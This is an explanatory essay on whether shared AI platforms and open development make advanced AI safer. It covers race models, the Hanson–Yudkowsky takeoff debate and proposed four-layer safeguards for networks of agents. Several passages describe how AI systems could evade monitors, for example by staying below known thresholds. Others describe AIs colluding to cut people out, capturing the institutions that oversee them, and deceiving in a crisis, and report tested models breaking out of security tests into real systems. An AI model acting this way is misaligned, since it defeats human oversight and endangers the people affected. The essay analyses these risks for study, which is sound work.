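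Funding also affects the price users pay for open-weight models. The House committees say that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses, supported by state funds and subsidised computing. Without that support, their models might lose some of their advantage.

Network effects, in which each new user makes something more useful to the others, are clearest for MCP. Each new server gives every harness another tool, and each new harness gives the servers' makers more potential users. Lenat hoped for a similar effect with OpenCyc, where hobbyists' additions would make it the standard store of knowledge for AI. But Cycorp would have had to select and check those additions before putting them into the full system, which most users couldn't get.

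Another advantage of the platforms that spread is that people can adopt them a piece at a time. A company can connect one tool through MCP without changing the rest of its software, and DoorDash can try a new model for one task and keep using others elsewhere. In contrast, someone who wanted Cyc's knowledge had to accept its language and categories first, and a Soar user has to organise an agent around Soar's decision cycle. Newell wanted psychologists to commit to a whole architecture because a theory that covers everything is easier to test, but that commitment is a drawback for an engineer with a single problem to solve.

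Easy access isn't enough, however. A free platform also has to do something useful soon after someone installs it. Soar is free and open source, and OpenCyc was a free download. IEEE Spectrum's *Playing With Cyc* describes a reviewer who downloaded more than half a gigabyte of OpenCyc and found its knowledge good on some subjects but not on others.

With so few cases, nobody can say exactly how much each factor contributed. Most plausibly, the successful designs gave people a quick benefit for a small commitment, and hardware, investment and network effects then increased their lead. This would also explain why good results on a few tasks haven't made a unified architecture popular. Newcomers have to learn the whole system before they find out whether it helps.

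### Is there already a shared platform?

A delivery firm could download a Qwen model, train it further on photographs of parcels with PyTorch, and connect it to a packing solver through MCP. The firm would then be using the same design, library, trained model and connection standard as thousands of other groups, and their systems would share some of the same faults.

No single organisation controls the MCP platform, and it isn't a unified architecture. MCP specifies how a language model can call a solver, but not when it should do so or whether it must follow the answer. The solver returns a finished plan, normally without the partial plans it generated along the way. Goertzel wants Hyperon's methods to share that kind of unfinished work. No widely adopted standard exists for sharing it, so each developer still decides how closely to integrate logic, learning and search.

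People who build unified architectures are already using parts of the common base. OmegaClaw's default language model is Claude, and Lenat and Marcus proposed combining Cyc with language models so each could check the other's answers. An MCP server could offer Cyc's reasoning or Hyperon's logic to any compatible harness, and users could try it without learning CycL or MeTTa. That would remove much of the commitment that has put people off, but, as with OmegaClaw, how well the logic was used would depend on the language model.

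## Is an openly shared platform safer?

Anyone can download PyTorch, Soar or a Qwen model, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep their strongest models on machines they control and sell access to them. It isn't obvious which arrangement would be safer for AGI. An open platform lets more people catch mistakes and makes it harder for a few to take control. But it also gives dangerous tools to people who want to do harm, and it may leave careful developers without enough of a lead to slow down.

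### Goertzel and Pitt's case for openness

Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, used their own project, OpenCog, as the main example. They thought nobody could guarantee that an AI far more intelligent than people would treat people well, so they looked for ways to improve the odds, and they suspected that the odds were better if the AI was developed openly.

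They distrusted "self-appointed elite groups" that claim to know what is best for everyone, however good the members are. They also cited Linus's law, the programmers' saying that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". In their experience, closed projects rarely get as much criticism as public code. Publication also lets outside theorists check the design for flaws. In Hyperon, for instance, an outsider might notice that a faulty process could delete the rule against stacking things on fragile parcels.

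They also thought secrecy protects a project less than it seems to. Outsiders could seize a secret project by force, someone could subvert its leaders, or a member could defect for money, for power or after a quarrel. They did not expect governments to stop AGI either. A ban that some countries ignored would push the work towards less careful countries, and AI research is harder to detect from abroad than a nuclear test.

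Goertzel and Pitt admitted that terrorists could fork an open project, meaning copy its code and develop it separately. They replied that plenty of dangerous technical knowledge is already public, and that terrorists have made little use of it because the people who join such groups can rarely turn published research into working systems. They could not estimate how strong this effect is. They said the two sides could not be compared rigorously and described their preference for openness as an intuition. The Singularity Institute for AI, which had helped to found OpenCog, had by then come to prefer closed development.

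Three of their nine proposals would work equally well in a closed project: building an AI that can learn several kinds of ethical knowledge, teaching it in stages, and giving it stable top-level goals. The other six benefit more from openness.

Two of them concern whose values the AI learns. Goertzel and Pitt wanted to connect it closely to the "Global Brain", their term for people, computers and the internet as one system. Many people would teach it ethics at the same time, for example by meeting it in virtual worlds, and online consultations would help to set its goals. They also wanted people who disagree to work through possible futures together in detail, as opponents did in South Africa to help end apartheid peacefully. They hoped to blend the views so that each side recognised enough of its own, rather than average them. If a company ran such consultations but kept its code secret,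 outsiders couldn't check whether it had used the agreed goals.

Two more points concern oversight. People should be closely involved while an AI first learns to improve itself, and a community of AGIs should be able to correct a member that goes wrong. Both are easier if many groups can see how the systems work.

The last two concern timing. Ethical theory should advance alongside the software, so theorists need access to real systems. Developers should also start early, while slow hardware and poor tools still limit the pace. In 2012 Goertzel and Pitt saw no danger of practical work outpacing the ethics. That was reasonable then, but hardware is now fast and the tools have improved, so the argument for starting early is now weak.

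One of their own examples also shows a weakness of open code. They imagine an "AGI Nanny", an AI with the power to stop anyone from building more advanced AI until people are ready for it. A team working on the Nanny might have to compete with a team rushing to build a rapidly self-improving AGI, each using its own fork of the same code.

### Which kinds of openness help

The philosopher Nick Bostrom studied that kind of competition in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), which separates openness about source code, research, data, safety methods, capabilities and goals. He expects almost any of these to do good in the short run, because more people can use the technology cheaply. He worries about the later period when AI reaches or passes human ability. People will then have to make AI do what its designers intend, which he calls the control problem, and ensure that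 whoever has it uses it for the common good, which he calls the political problem.

Openness about safety methods seems beneficial. If one laboratory finds a way to stop a parcel loader from hiding its breakages, every laboratory can use it. Bostrom's only caveat is that sharing the method should not reveal too much else. Openness about goals helps projects with widely shared aims gain support, and it can also build trust. A developer that expects to benefit from a rival's success has less reason to cut corners to beat that rival.

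Sharing code puts more groups close to the front, because groups with the same algorithms differ mainly in computing power and data. Suppose the leading developer has a working AI but needs six more months to build and test its controls. It can wait if it has a year's lead, but if it has only a month's, someone else will finish first, and in a large field at least one competitor will probably go ahead without the controls. A close race is also a problem if controls make an AI less effective. A developer with a comfortable lead could, at least for a while, use a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, but this wouldn't be possible in a close race.

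Publishing capabilities has mixed effects. It gives governments and the public time to prepare, but it may also intensify the race.

Bostrom partly accepts the argument about reviewers. Outsiders who can inspect a system can make it safer, but they can also make it more powerful, so openness helps the balance only if it improves safety more than power. He thinks it might, because developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about ability, which is easier to test, and outsiders are less likely to share their optimism. Outsiders may also care more about safety because everyone benefits from it. But safety research tends to be open already, so more openness could mostly speed up other research. He doesn't claim to know the net effect, but he considers the loss of time to pause an important drawback.

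The risk of openness also depends on timing. Code published many years before the critical period would probably have spread by then anyway, so publishing it early adds little risk. A project could therefore start open and close later, but Bostrom points out that people then can't treat its early openness as a binding promise to share the benefits.

Another compromise is to publish only some of the code. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) suggests releasing the objective function, which defines what the AI is trying to achieve, without the code that achieves it. The owner of an AI that loads parcels could publish its penalties of 1 for leaving a parcel behind and 10 for crushing one, but keep its planner private. Anyone could then object that 10 is too low. This suits a design with a separate cost module, such as LeCun's. It is less useful for a language model, because knowing that developers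 trained it to predict text and follow instructions isn't enough to predict what it will do in a new situation.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the worry about close races into a mathematical model. It has five variables:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ.
- µ sets how much capability matters compared with taking risks. When µ is small, cutting precautions can easily change who wins.
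- s is the level of precautions a team chooses, from 0 to 1. It is also the probability that the team's AI is safe if that team wins.
- e is enmity, from 0 to 1. At 0, teams don't mind who succeeds. At 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus precautions (c − s) wins. A safe AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − e to every other team. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

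Suppose two teams know each other's capability, enmity is 0.5, and the leader is ahead by 0.1. If the leader sets its precautions at 0.6, the second team can win by setting its own just below 0.5, which is worth almost 0.5 to it. Letting the leader win is worth only 0.6 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.3. So the second team cuts its precautions, and the leader has to cut its own to stay ahead. This continues until the second team has nothing to gain by overtaking. If the lead is Δ, that happens when

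s − Δ = s(1 − e), which gives s = Δ / e.

The leader therefore ends up with precautions of 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. With the same enmity and other leads, the results are:

| Lead | Leader's precautions | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 1.0 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 90% |

Common code would reduce the lead, but Armstrong and colleagues also list sharing technology among the ways to reduce enmity. By the formula, sharing makes this race safer only if it reduces enmity by a larger factor than it reduces the lead. For example, if a shared platform cuts the lead from 0.4 to 0.1, enmity has to fall from 0.5 to 0.125 just to keep the risk at 20%.

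A platform could also bring in more teams. With µ and e both equal to 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% for two teams and 83% for five.

Publishing capabilities has a less predictable effect. With two teams and the same values, the risk is 67% whether teams know each other's capabilities or only their own. It falls to 50% only if they don't know even their own. So hiding test results from a rival wouldn't change the risk in this case, although it can lower or raise it with other values.

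The percentages depend on invented numbers and are not forecasts. The model also leaves out several things that a common platform would change. It includes only the winner's AI, so a group far behind can do no harm. It has no platform owner who could make safety tests a condition of use. It also assumes that precautions always slow a group down, whereas a platform could give everyone a tested safety tool without slowing them.

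A free safety tool can lead developers to take fewer precautions, which reduces its benefit and can even raise the risk. Suppose the tool halves the chance of disaster at every level of precautions, and enmity is still 0.5. The second team could now drop all its precautions and still have a 50% chance of building a safe AI, so it is more willing to gamble. The leader must then cut its own precautions to stay ahead. With a lead of 0.1, its precautions fall from 0.2 to 0.1, and the risk falls from 80% to 45%. With a lead of 0.4, its precautions fall from 0.8 to 0.4, and the risk rises from 20% to 30%. So free safety tools help most in a close race, which is the kind an open platform tends to create. When the leader is further ahead, developers would need some agreement not to respond to the tools by taking more risks.

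### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent cyberattacks provide some evidence on whether malicious groups lack the skill to use open technology. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) says attackers in many sectors increasingly delegate work to machines. They use what the NCSC calls agentic offensive frameworks, software that developers originally made for red teaming (attacking a system to test its defences).

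*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's explanation that attacks have become cheaper because these frameworks are widely available and attackers can combine them with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers provide illicit access to models hosted on someone else's machines. The frameworks work faster than people, search exhaustively and learn from failures immediately. One of them, Artex, was reportedly used to compromise the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

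This is a clear case of people attacking with tools made for defence. It also weakens Goertzel and Pitt's reassurance, which assumed that malicious groups lacked people who could turn public knowledge into working systems. An AI agent can now do much of that work.

The evidence against open-weight models in particular is weaker. The NCSC named two sources of AI models, and Martin gives no figures for how many attacks used each. If open-weight models disappeared, some attackers would presumably turn to the resellers, though they would pay more and the model's owner could cut them off. The NCSC also found that the attacks exploited no new weaknesses and that the tools gave typical attackers no new capability. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were also easy to detect, although future tools may be stealthier.

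These findings may not apply to other kinds of misuse. Bostrom gives the example of a microorganism that is cheap to engineer but prohibitively expensive to defend against. If AI made it possible to engineer one, each additional group with access to the AI would add to the danger, and a software update could not fix the problem. Open-weight models are a particular concern because nobody can recall them.

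Closed models have had accidents too. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in the summer of 2026, security tests of models made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google went wrong when the models gained access to real systems. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. So a company's control over a model doesn't guarantee that the model stays within its test, though a company that hosts the model can stop it afterwards.

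There is also new evidence on Linus's law, named after Linus Torvalds, the creator of the open-source Linux kernel. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports on a November speech in which the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said the Linux project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month. Horne said AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. Anyone could have looked for those flaws earlier, so public access is not enough unless someone checks the code. AI can do more of that checking, but the code doesn't need to be public. A company can run an AI reviewer on its private code, and Horne said major technology providers were also fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update.

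Open-weight models also help safety researchers. With the weights, a researcher can record a model's internal activity while it answers, switch off parts of the model, or train a flaw into it to see whether a safety test detects the flaw. Other researchers can repeat the experiment on the same version, whereas a company can change or withdraw a hosted model. Bostrom wanted this kind of outside scrutiny, as did Goertzel and Pitt.

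Results from an open-weight model may not hold for a stronger closed one. Research that identifies which internal activity makes a model refuse dangerous requests also shows people with access to the weights what to remove to stop those refusals. Companies could instead give selected researchers full access to a closed model. This would provide much of the research benefit of open weights with less risk of misuse, but the companies would decide which critics get access.

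### Who controls the platform

A company that runs a closed platform can stop everything while it fixes a fault, as Bostrom's six-month example requires. But everyone else has to trust the people in charge, who can change their minds or lose control of the company.

Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, said that the best defence against misuse of AI was to give it to as many people as possible, so that no small group would have far more power than everyone else. Goertzel praised the project but noted on his website that it hadn't committed to long-term openness. OpenAI now keeps its most capable models closed, and people who had relied on its early openness to prevent a concentration of power had no way to make the company stay open.

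Publishing the code makes it harder for one developer to keep the benefits for itself, but it doesn't distribute power evenly. If everyone has the algorithms, the advantage goes to whoever has the most computing power. Bostrom expects this to favour governments and others who are already rich and powerful. The same applies to open-weight models, since few of the firms that use them could afford to train the next version.

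Openness helps small groups if what they lack is an idea rather than computing power. Bostrom illustrates this with a model that he admits is too simple to be realistic. Suppose one researcher has a 9.5% chance of finding any particular idea in a given period. Ten working together then have a 63% chance, which is 6.6 times as high. If building AGI takes three ideas and everyone works in secret, the group of ten is 6.6³, or about 290, times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher. If two of the ideas are already public, the group is only 6.6 times as likely to succeed. Openness therefore reduces the advantage of large organisations, but the small group that benefits might be careless.

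A decentralised network is meant to prevent anyone from taking control. Goertzel and Pitt suggested that volunteers could run OpenCog together on their own computers. They compared this with the file-sharing network BitTorrent and the digital currency Bitcoin, which have no central operator and work as long as most of the computers follow the original design. They argued that one person would be very unlikely to gain control of enough of a very large network, though it wouldn't be impossible.

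However, a majority of computers need not belong to a majority of people, since one company could own 501 of a network's 1,000 nodes. Bitcoin counts computing power instead, which also favours whoever can afford the most hardware.

Another problem with the comparison is that there is no similarly simple way to check whether an AI's plan is good for people. A BitTorrent program can tell whether another computer is sharing its part of a file, and a Bitcoin node can check that a payment has a valid signature. But every node running an AI could run the software exactly as written and still pursue a goal that its designers got wrong.

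A network would also be hard to pause. The operator of a closed platform can switch it off, whereas the owners of thousands of computers would first have to agree that something was wrong. If they were earning money from the AI, some would have a reason to keep it running. Decentralisation therefore protects better against a person who tries to seize a working system than against a system that has become dangerous.

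## Would general ability arise in one project or across a network?

Where general ability first appears affects how hard it would be to stop a dangerous AI. It might appear in one project that pulls far ahead of the others, or across many companies whose systems improve together. The difference matters most during takeoff, the period when AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute argued about this question on a shared blog in 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Yudkowsky expected that an AI would at some point become able to improve itself and then leave everything else far behind, perhaps within weeks. They called this "foom". Hanson also expected very fast growth, but thought the whole economy would share in it.

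### Shared parts or separate minds

Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that uses its tools to make better tools and keeps the improvements to itself until it can take over most industries. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who understood by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools didn't make the team much better at improving its tools, and in the early 1970s it lost most of its funding and broke up. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough, because most tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

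He applied this to AI in a post called "Shared AI Wins". He argued that new technologies start out in many incompatible forms and then converge as people discover what works. AI developers with common standards could also share "content", his term for the many small, separable pieces of knowledge in a system. (He used "architecture" for the features that are hardest to separate out.) Someone starting from scratch would rarely beat a group that had been pooling its content for years.

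Yudkowsky thought it would be very hard for AIs to trade cognitive content. Suppose two AIs see an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of the apple and builds further ideas on it, so their thoughts are effectively in different languages, even if both run the same code. Different architectures would make this worse. In 2008 a programmer could get a database of chess games but not a ready-made understanding of chess, and it was usually easier to let each new program learn from raw examples. Improvements to an AI's code wouldn't spread either, because a change written for one design wouldn't fit another.

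An AI could get around this if it understood a new algorithm well enough to rewrite it for its own design. But such an AI could do AI research, so Yudkowsky thought takeoff would already have started by then.

He also doubted that a collection of specialists could do everything people do. He compared the idea to an economy that can make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs. A program can beat people at chess in a narrow, inhuman way, but one that could replace a biology researcher would have to form hypotheses, plan ahead and use very abstract ideas. With those abilities, it could learn many other jobs too.

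### How large a lead, and who could stop it

Yudkowsky's argument for a large lead started from the rule of thumb that computing power doubles every 18 months. Human researchers achieved that rate even though their brains never got faster. Suppose the researchers are programs that run on the newest chips. The first doubling takes 18 months, but then they think twice as fast, so the next takes 9 months, the one after that 4.5, and so on. Any number of doublings takes less than 36 months in total. Yudkowsky didn't expect this to go on forever, only as long as chips would have kept improving anyway.

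Hanson replied that anyone can make a model that predicts explosive growth by including only two factors that speed each other up. In real economies, dozens of factors interact and people make the easiest improvements first, so growth is usually exponential at a steady rate, with rare jumps to a faster one.

He also estimated how many insights a takeover would need. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million. But he assumed that an AI able to take over the world would need roughly the combined capacity of everyone in it, which he put at ten orders of magnitude more than one person's. That would take about 33 doublings, and more if the AI started below human level. Yudkowsky thought an AI could develop advanced nanotechnology after improving by two to six orders of magnitude beyond the point where self-improvement takes off, and that it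 would then improve much further.

If Yudkowsky was right, outsiders would have almost no chance to intervene, because the system would go from too weak to notice to too strong to stop. He later said his argument would still hold if this took two years. Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years might be difficult but had precedents. If a project did stay secure that long, perhaps only its builders could stop the AI, which is one reason he wanted them to get its goals right beforehand.

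In Hanson's scenario no project gets far enough ahead to defeat the rest, so courts, insurers and rivals have time to react. He compared AIs to pit bulls, whose owners should have to show that they can pay if the dogs hurt a neighbour. A developer might do this by buying insurance, and insurers who feared a large claim would test the AI and slow its development if necessary.

But nobody can switch off a whole economy, and Yudkowsky thought people would be in danger even if no single AI dominated. AIs might learn to install one another's improvements, but human brains couldn't. If the AIs didn't care about people, they would all gain by agreeing to cut people out. Hanson replied that AIs would need property rights and similar institutions to keep peace among themselves, and that exterminating people would threaten those institutions. However, many societies have protected property rights among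 their own members while taking land from people they excluded.

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the pioneers of farming and industry did of theirs. Hanson described the debate in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*. He thought it quite unlikely that one team could find an innovation powerful enough to take it from tiny to world-dominating within a few weeks. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards.

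One commenter objected that this argument doesn't cover governments, which start with far more resources and are better at keeping secrets. The Soviet Union tested a nuclear weapon four years after the United States, and a four-year lead in human-level AI could be enough for a local takeoff. So a large organisation with a private lead is a third possibility, between an unnoticed small team and the whole world economy.

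### Who predicted better?

About 15 years after the original debate, an essay on the forum LessWrong, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, compared their predictions with what had happened:

| Issue | Who was closer | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc a promising approach? | Yudkowsky | Leading AI systems have no need of its knowledge |
| Will AI come before emulations of human brains? | Yudkowsky, slightly | Emulations still look distant |
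| Can AI systems share what they have learned? | Hanson | Developers reuse trained networks in new systems |
| Do one project's improvements help others? | Hanson | A better transformer helps with text, speech and images |
| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Hanson | Progress has depended on huge increases in computing |
| Is human knowledge unimportant, given a good design? | Unclear | AlphaGo Zero didn't need it, but language models do |
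| Do simple designs generalise widely? | Unclear | They do, but neither man clearly predicted it |

The essay concluded that Hanson did a little better overall, though a reader who gave Cyc enough weight could call it a draw. Hanson's clearest mistake was expecting serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge. He was right that developers would build on a shared stock of content, but that content turned out to be ordinary text and the networks trained on it.

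There is strong evidence from sharing between AI systems against Yudkowsky's claim that different systems would think in different languages. For example, developers can average the weights of two image generators that have the same design and training data but were later adjusted differently, and get a network that meaningfully combines the two. However, in these cases people are moving parts between systems, and the essay acknowledges that AIs weren't yet trading knowledge themselves.

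Yudkowsky's largest error was about computing power. He estimated that a desktop computer from 2008, and perhaps even one from 1996, could run a mind as intelligent as a person's. But the computing used to train AI doubled about every six months from 2012 to 2020, growing by a factor of about 65,000. This makes a takeoff in somebody's basement much less likely. It also means that only a few organisations can afford to train a leading model, so it is weaker evidence for Hanson's broad, shared growth than it is against a basement takeoff.

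Readers disagreed about some of the scores. One commenter suspected that *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* interpreted Hanson's predictions in ways he wouldn't have accepted. Another argued that if people still dispute how a prediction turned out, it may have been too vague to count as one.

### Common designs and private models in 2026

Designs have converged further since then, with the spread of the transformer, PyTorch, MCP and open-weight models. Agents built on language models can also exchange knowledge directly. If an agent that loads parcels discovers that a certain shop packs lamps badly, it can write this down in English for another company's agent to read. Yudkowsky's two AIs with incompatible ideas of an apple would now have a common language, but they could share only what they can put into words or code.

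Companies with compatible systems don't have to share their improvements. The leading ones keep their strongest models to themselves, including some they haven't released, and increasingly use AI in their own research. Yudkowsky expected improvements to stay local because nobody else could use them, but they could also stay local because companies keep them secret.

Describing this kind of lead in months, as people often do, can be misleading because the gap in ability can grow while the delay stays the same. Suppose outsiders always match the leading company six months later. If the company improves by one unit of ability a month, it is six units ahead. If AI researchers then raise its pace to four units a month and the delay doesn't change, six months later it will be 24 units ahead. The lead in ability stays small only if outsiders also get faster at catching up, for example because they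 have similar AI researchers.

The record so far fits Hanson's view better. In "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", Yudkowsky described a path in which researchers push an AI to average human ability because it can't yet improve itself. He thought this unlikely and said it would count against him to some degree. It fairly describes most progress so far, although AI is doing more and more of the work. He also predicted that such an AI would not continue smoothly to well above human level without setting off an intelligence explosion. It is too early to test that prediction. If a local takeoff does happen, it will most likely start in one of a few large companies rather than in the small team Yudkowsky had in mind.

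### A general network of specialists

In Hanson's scenario, many AIs improved one another. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggested in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that the network itself could be the first AGI, a "patchwork AGI" made up of agents that are not general on their own. They build on Eric Drexler's earlier argument that very advanced abilities would come from many limited AI services working together.

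The case for a network is mainly economic. The best model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses will use cheaper models that are good enough, and there will still be a market for specialized agents. Agents also differ in their tools, their permissions and the programs built around them. Common standards such as MCP let them find and use one another's skills.

Their example is a report on a company's finances:

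1. Agent A, the orchestrator, receives the request and divides it up.
2. Agent B searches for market news and the company's official filings.
3. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts the figures. Say revenue rose from $80 million to $92 million.
4. Agent D runs code and calculates that this is growth of 15%.
5. Agent A combines the results into a summary.

None of the four could have produced the report alone. Producing one report isn't general ability, but the orchestrator could send the next request to a lawyer agent, a chemistry agent or the parcel loader. If the network could handle enough different kinds of work this way, it would meet the definition of AGI.

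The change could be sudden. Suppose a network includes specialists for 100 kinds of work, but the orchestrator can correctly divide up and assign only 30. If someone installs a new orchestrator that can manage 90, the network's range triples at once, though no specialist has improved. A network might not even need an orchestrator, since agents could find others in a directory and pay for their help. Agents could also hire people for narrow jobs. Tomašev and colleagues would still count the result as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the goals and coordinated the work.

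If general ability arose across a network, nobody would release the system, so there would be no obvious moment to test it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for networks that regularly solve problems in many different fields that none of their members can solve alone. Another sign would be an "intelligence core", their term for a group of agents whose connections become dense and stable.

There are two reasons to doubt that a patchwork would come first. Errors accumulate when agents depend on each other's work. If each agent is right 95% of the time and nobody checks the results, a chain of four succeeds 81% of the time and a chain of twenty only 36%. A patchwork also needs an orchestrator, and an agent that can break down any task and judge the answers must already be close to general. Yudkowsky made much the same point with his example of toasters.

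Single models have also improved quickly. Tomašev and colleagues pointed out that most models couldn't complete software tasks that take people more than about three hours. The strongest models now often complete tasks that take a day or more, and OpenAI has suggested that Astra may already be close to AGI by itself.

General ability could also arise in a network that belongs to a single project. Tomašev and colleagues note that the agents could be copies of one model, which would make it easier for them to coordinate. A company could run thousands of copies of its best model as a research team. It would own the whole network and could keep the team's discoveries private.

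### Four layers of safeguards

Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents should trade with each other inside a controlled market. They argue that this may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can regulate visible transactions more easily than an AGI's hidden internal reasoning. They propose four layers of safeguards because they don't expect any one safeguard to be enough.

The first is the design of the market. Agents would reach the outside world only through monitored channels, and people would approve important actions. Each agent would have an identity it couldn't forge, linked to a legal owner, and a tamper-proof record would show who did what. An agent registered as a data analyst would get only the access an analyst needs. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop trading if activity rose suddenly, much as stock exchanges halt trading in a crash. Fees would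 discourage harm to others. For example, an agent that filled a shared database with near-duplicates would pay more than one that added something new.

Before taking on a risky job, an agent would also have to deposit a bond. Suppose it could gain $1,000 by cutting corners but had a one in five chance of being caught and losing both the gain and the bond. The bond would have to exceed $4,000 for cutting corners to lose money on average. This deters cheating only if the agent or its owner cares about the money and the overseers can estimate how often they catch cheats.

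The second layer covers each agent separately. Agents would have to pass tests of their resistance to attack before entering the market, and again as the tests improved. Each would run inside its own sandbox, an environment that limits what it can affect. Authorised people would be able to interrupt an agent and any work it had passed on to others, because stopping the orchestrator doesn't help if twenty other agents carry on with its instructions.

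Monitoring is the third layer. Software would watch for sudden jumps in the network's ability, growing concentrations of computing power and possible intelligence cores. Some thresholds would be secret, since agents could learn to stay just below a known limit. Independent, trained people would investigate alarms and could intervene. Other teams would attack the market to find its weaknesses.

The fourth layer is external regulation. Company law already holds a firm responsible for what its employees do together, and lawmakers could treat groups of agents similarly. Insurers could charge more for risky agents or refuse to cover them, as Hanson suggested in 2008. Regulation would also limit how much power one agent, owner or group could accumulate, and would include international agreements to keep dangerous agents from escaping the rules by moving abroad.

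### Safe parts and an unsafe whole

The market and monitoring layers are necessary because a group of individually safe agents can still do harm. Suppose a bridge can carry 10 tonnes, and two delivery agents each check that their own van weighs less than that. Each van weighs 6 tonnes, so both pass. But if the agents send the vans across together, the load is 12 tonnes, a problem that no test of either agent alone would reveal.

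Pricing programs are a more realistic case. Tomašev and colleagues cite economic research showing that such programs can learn to keep prices high without communicating, using only market data. Each program is designed only to earn money for its owner, but customers pay as if the sellers had formed a cartel.

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) cites a simulated economy, La Serenissima, in which 31.4% of agents behaved deceptively during crises although nothing explicitly rewarded deception. The deceptive agents also built up wealth faster than the honest ones. This is weaker evidence, because Ruan's organisation promotes a blockchain system for governing agents and so has an interest in the problem, and because one simulation can't show how common such behaviour would be elsewhere. The simulation suggests that an agent which behaves well in ordinary conditions may not do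 so in a crisis, but it isn't a clear case of safe agents forming an unsafe system, since the individual agents were deceptive.

The proposed safeguards have problems too, many of which Tomašev and colleagues admit. The market is useful only if its agents can affect the real world, but every channel that lets them do so could also let something dangerous out. Agents may act too fast for people to check, or manipulate the people checking. Careful agents may be slower and more expensive than careless ones and lose business to them. Tomašev and colleagues hope that customers will pay extra for certified agents, but it isn't always possible to estimate the risks of a complex task in advance.

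The central system that identifies, fines and stops agents is also a target, because whoever captured it could use it against everyone else. The patchwork AGI itself might capture it. This concern resembles Yudkowsky's objection to Hanson. Institutions can restrain a group of AIs only as long as the AIs can't take over the institutions or do without them.

Getting agents into the market is an even more basic difficulty. Many already work on the open internet, and Tomašev and colleagues say many of their measures still need to be developed. A company that runs thousands of copies of one model on its own machines doesn't need to trade with anyone, so market rules wouldn't constrain the private lead that now seems the most likely route to a local takeoff.

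Finally, the four layers could also fail together. If each layer independently misses 10% of dangerous events, only one event in 10,000 gets past all four. But if they all rely on the same AI model to spot trouble, they could miss the same events, and as many as one in ten could get through.

### What would favour each picture?

Measuring where a leading company's improvements come from would help decide between Hanson's view and Yudkowsky's. Hanson's is the better one if most still come from outside, through published research, shared tools and better chips, while Yudkowsky's is better if most come from the company's own AI and its rivals don't benefit. Outsiders can't measure this from released products. They would need to know how much a company's internal models speed up its research, and how those models compare with the best open-weight model on the same date.

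The pace of progress after AI takes over most AI research would also be evidence. It would count heavily against Yudkowsky's view if improvement stayed smooth and several companies remained close together. A growing gap in ability between the leader and its rivals would count against Hanson's view, even if the rivals stayed the same number of months behind.

The patchwork hypothesis is easier to test. Researchers could give a network of different specialists a broad set of tasks, then give its best member the same tasks, tools and total budget. If the network did much better in most fields, that would support the hypothesis. If the single agent did just as well, the specialists might still save money, but they wouldn't be the source of general ability.

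A third version of the test would replace all the specialists with copies of the best model. If the copies performed as well as the mixed network, general ability would depend on having many agents but not on having different kinds. The model's owner could then build the whole network alone, and limiting any one company's lead would matter more than regulating trade between agents.

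## Do shared components make failures spread?

A network of AI agents that are all copies of one model has the same weaknesses in every copy. How dangerous that is depends partly on what counts as a disaster. Suppose 100 warehouses each run a parcel loader with a 1% chance of a serious fault in any year. As in the packaging example in the first section, the average is the same whether or not the loaders share a part, but the chances of a bad year are very different:

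| What happens in a year | Independent faults | 10% of faults from a shared part | All faults from a shared part |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 loader fails | 63% | 60% | 1% |
| At least 5 fail | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1% |
| All 100 fail | practically 0 | 0.1% | 1% |

The middle column splits failures into independent and common-cause ones, as engineers do when they assess nuclear plants. PTC's *Beta Factor Model* describes the simplest version, in which a common cause makes every component in a group fail at once. Beta is the share of each component's failures that have a common cause. Here it is 10%, so each loader's 1% chance of failure splits into a 0.9% chance of failing by itself and a 0.1% chance of all 100 failing together.

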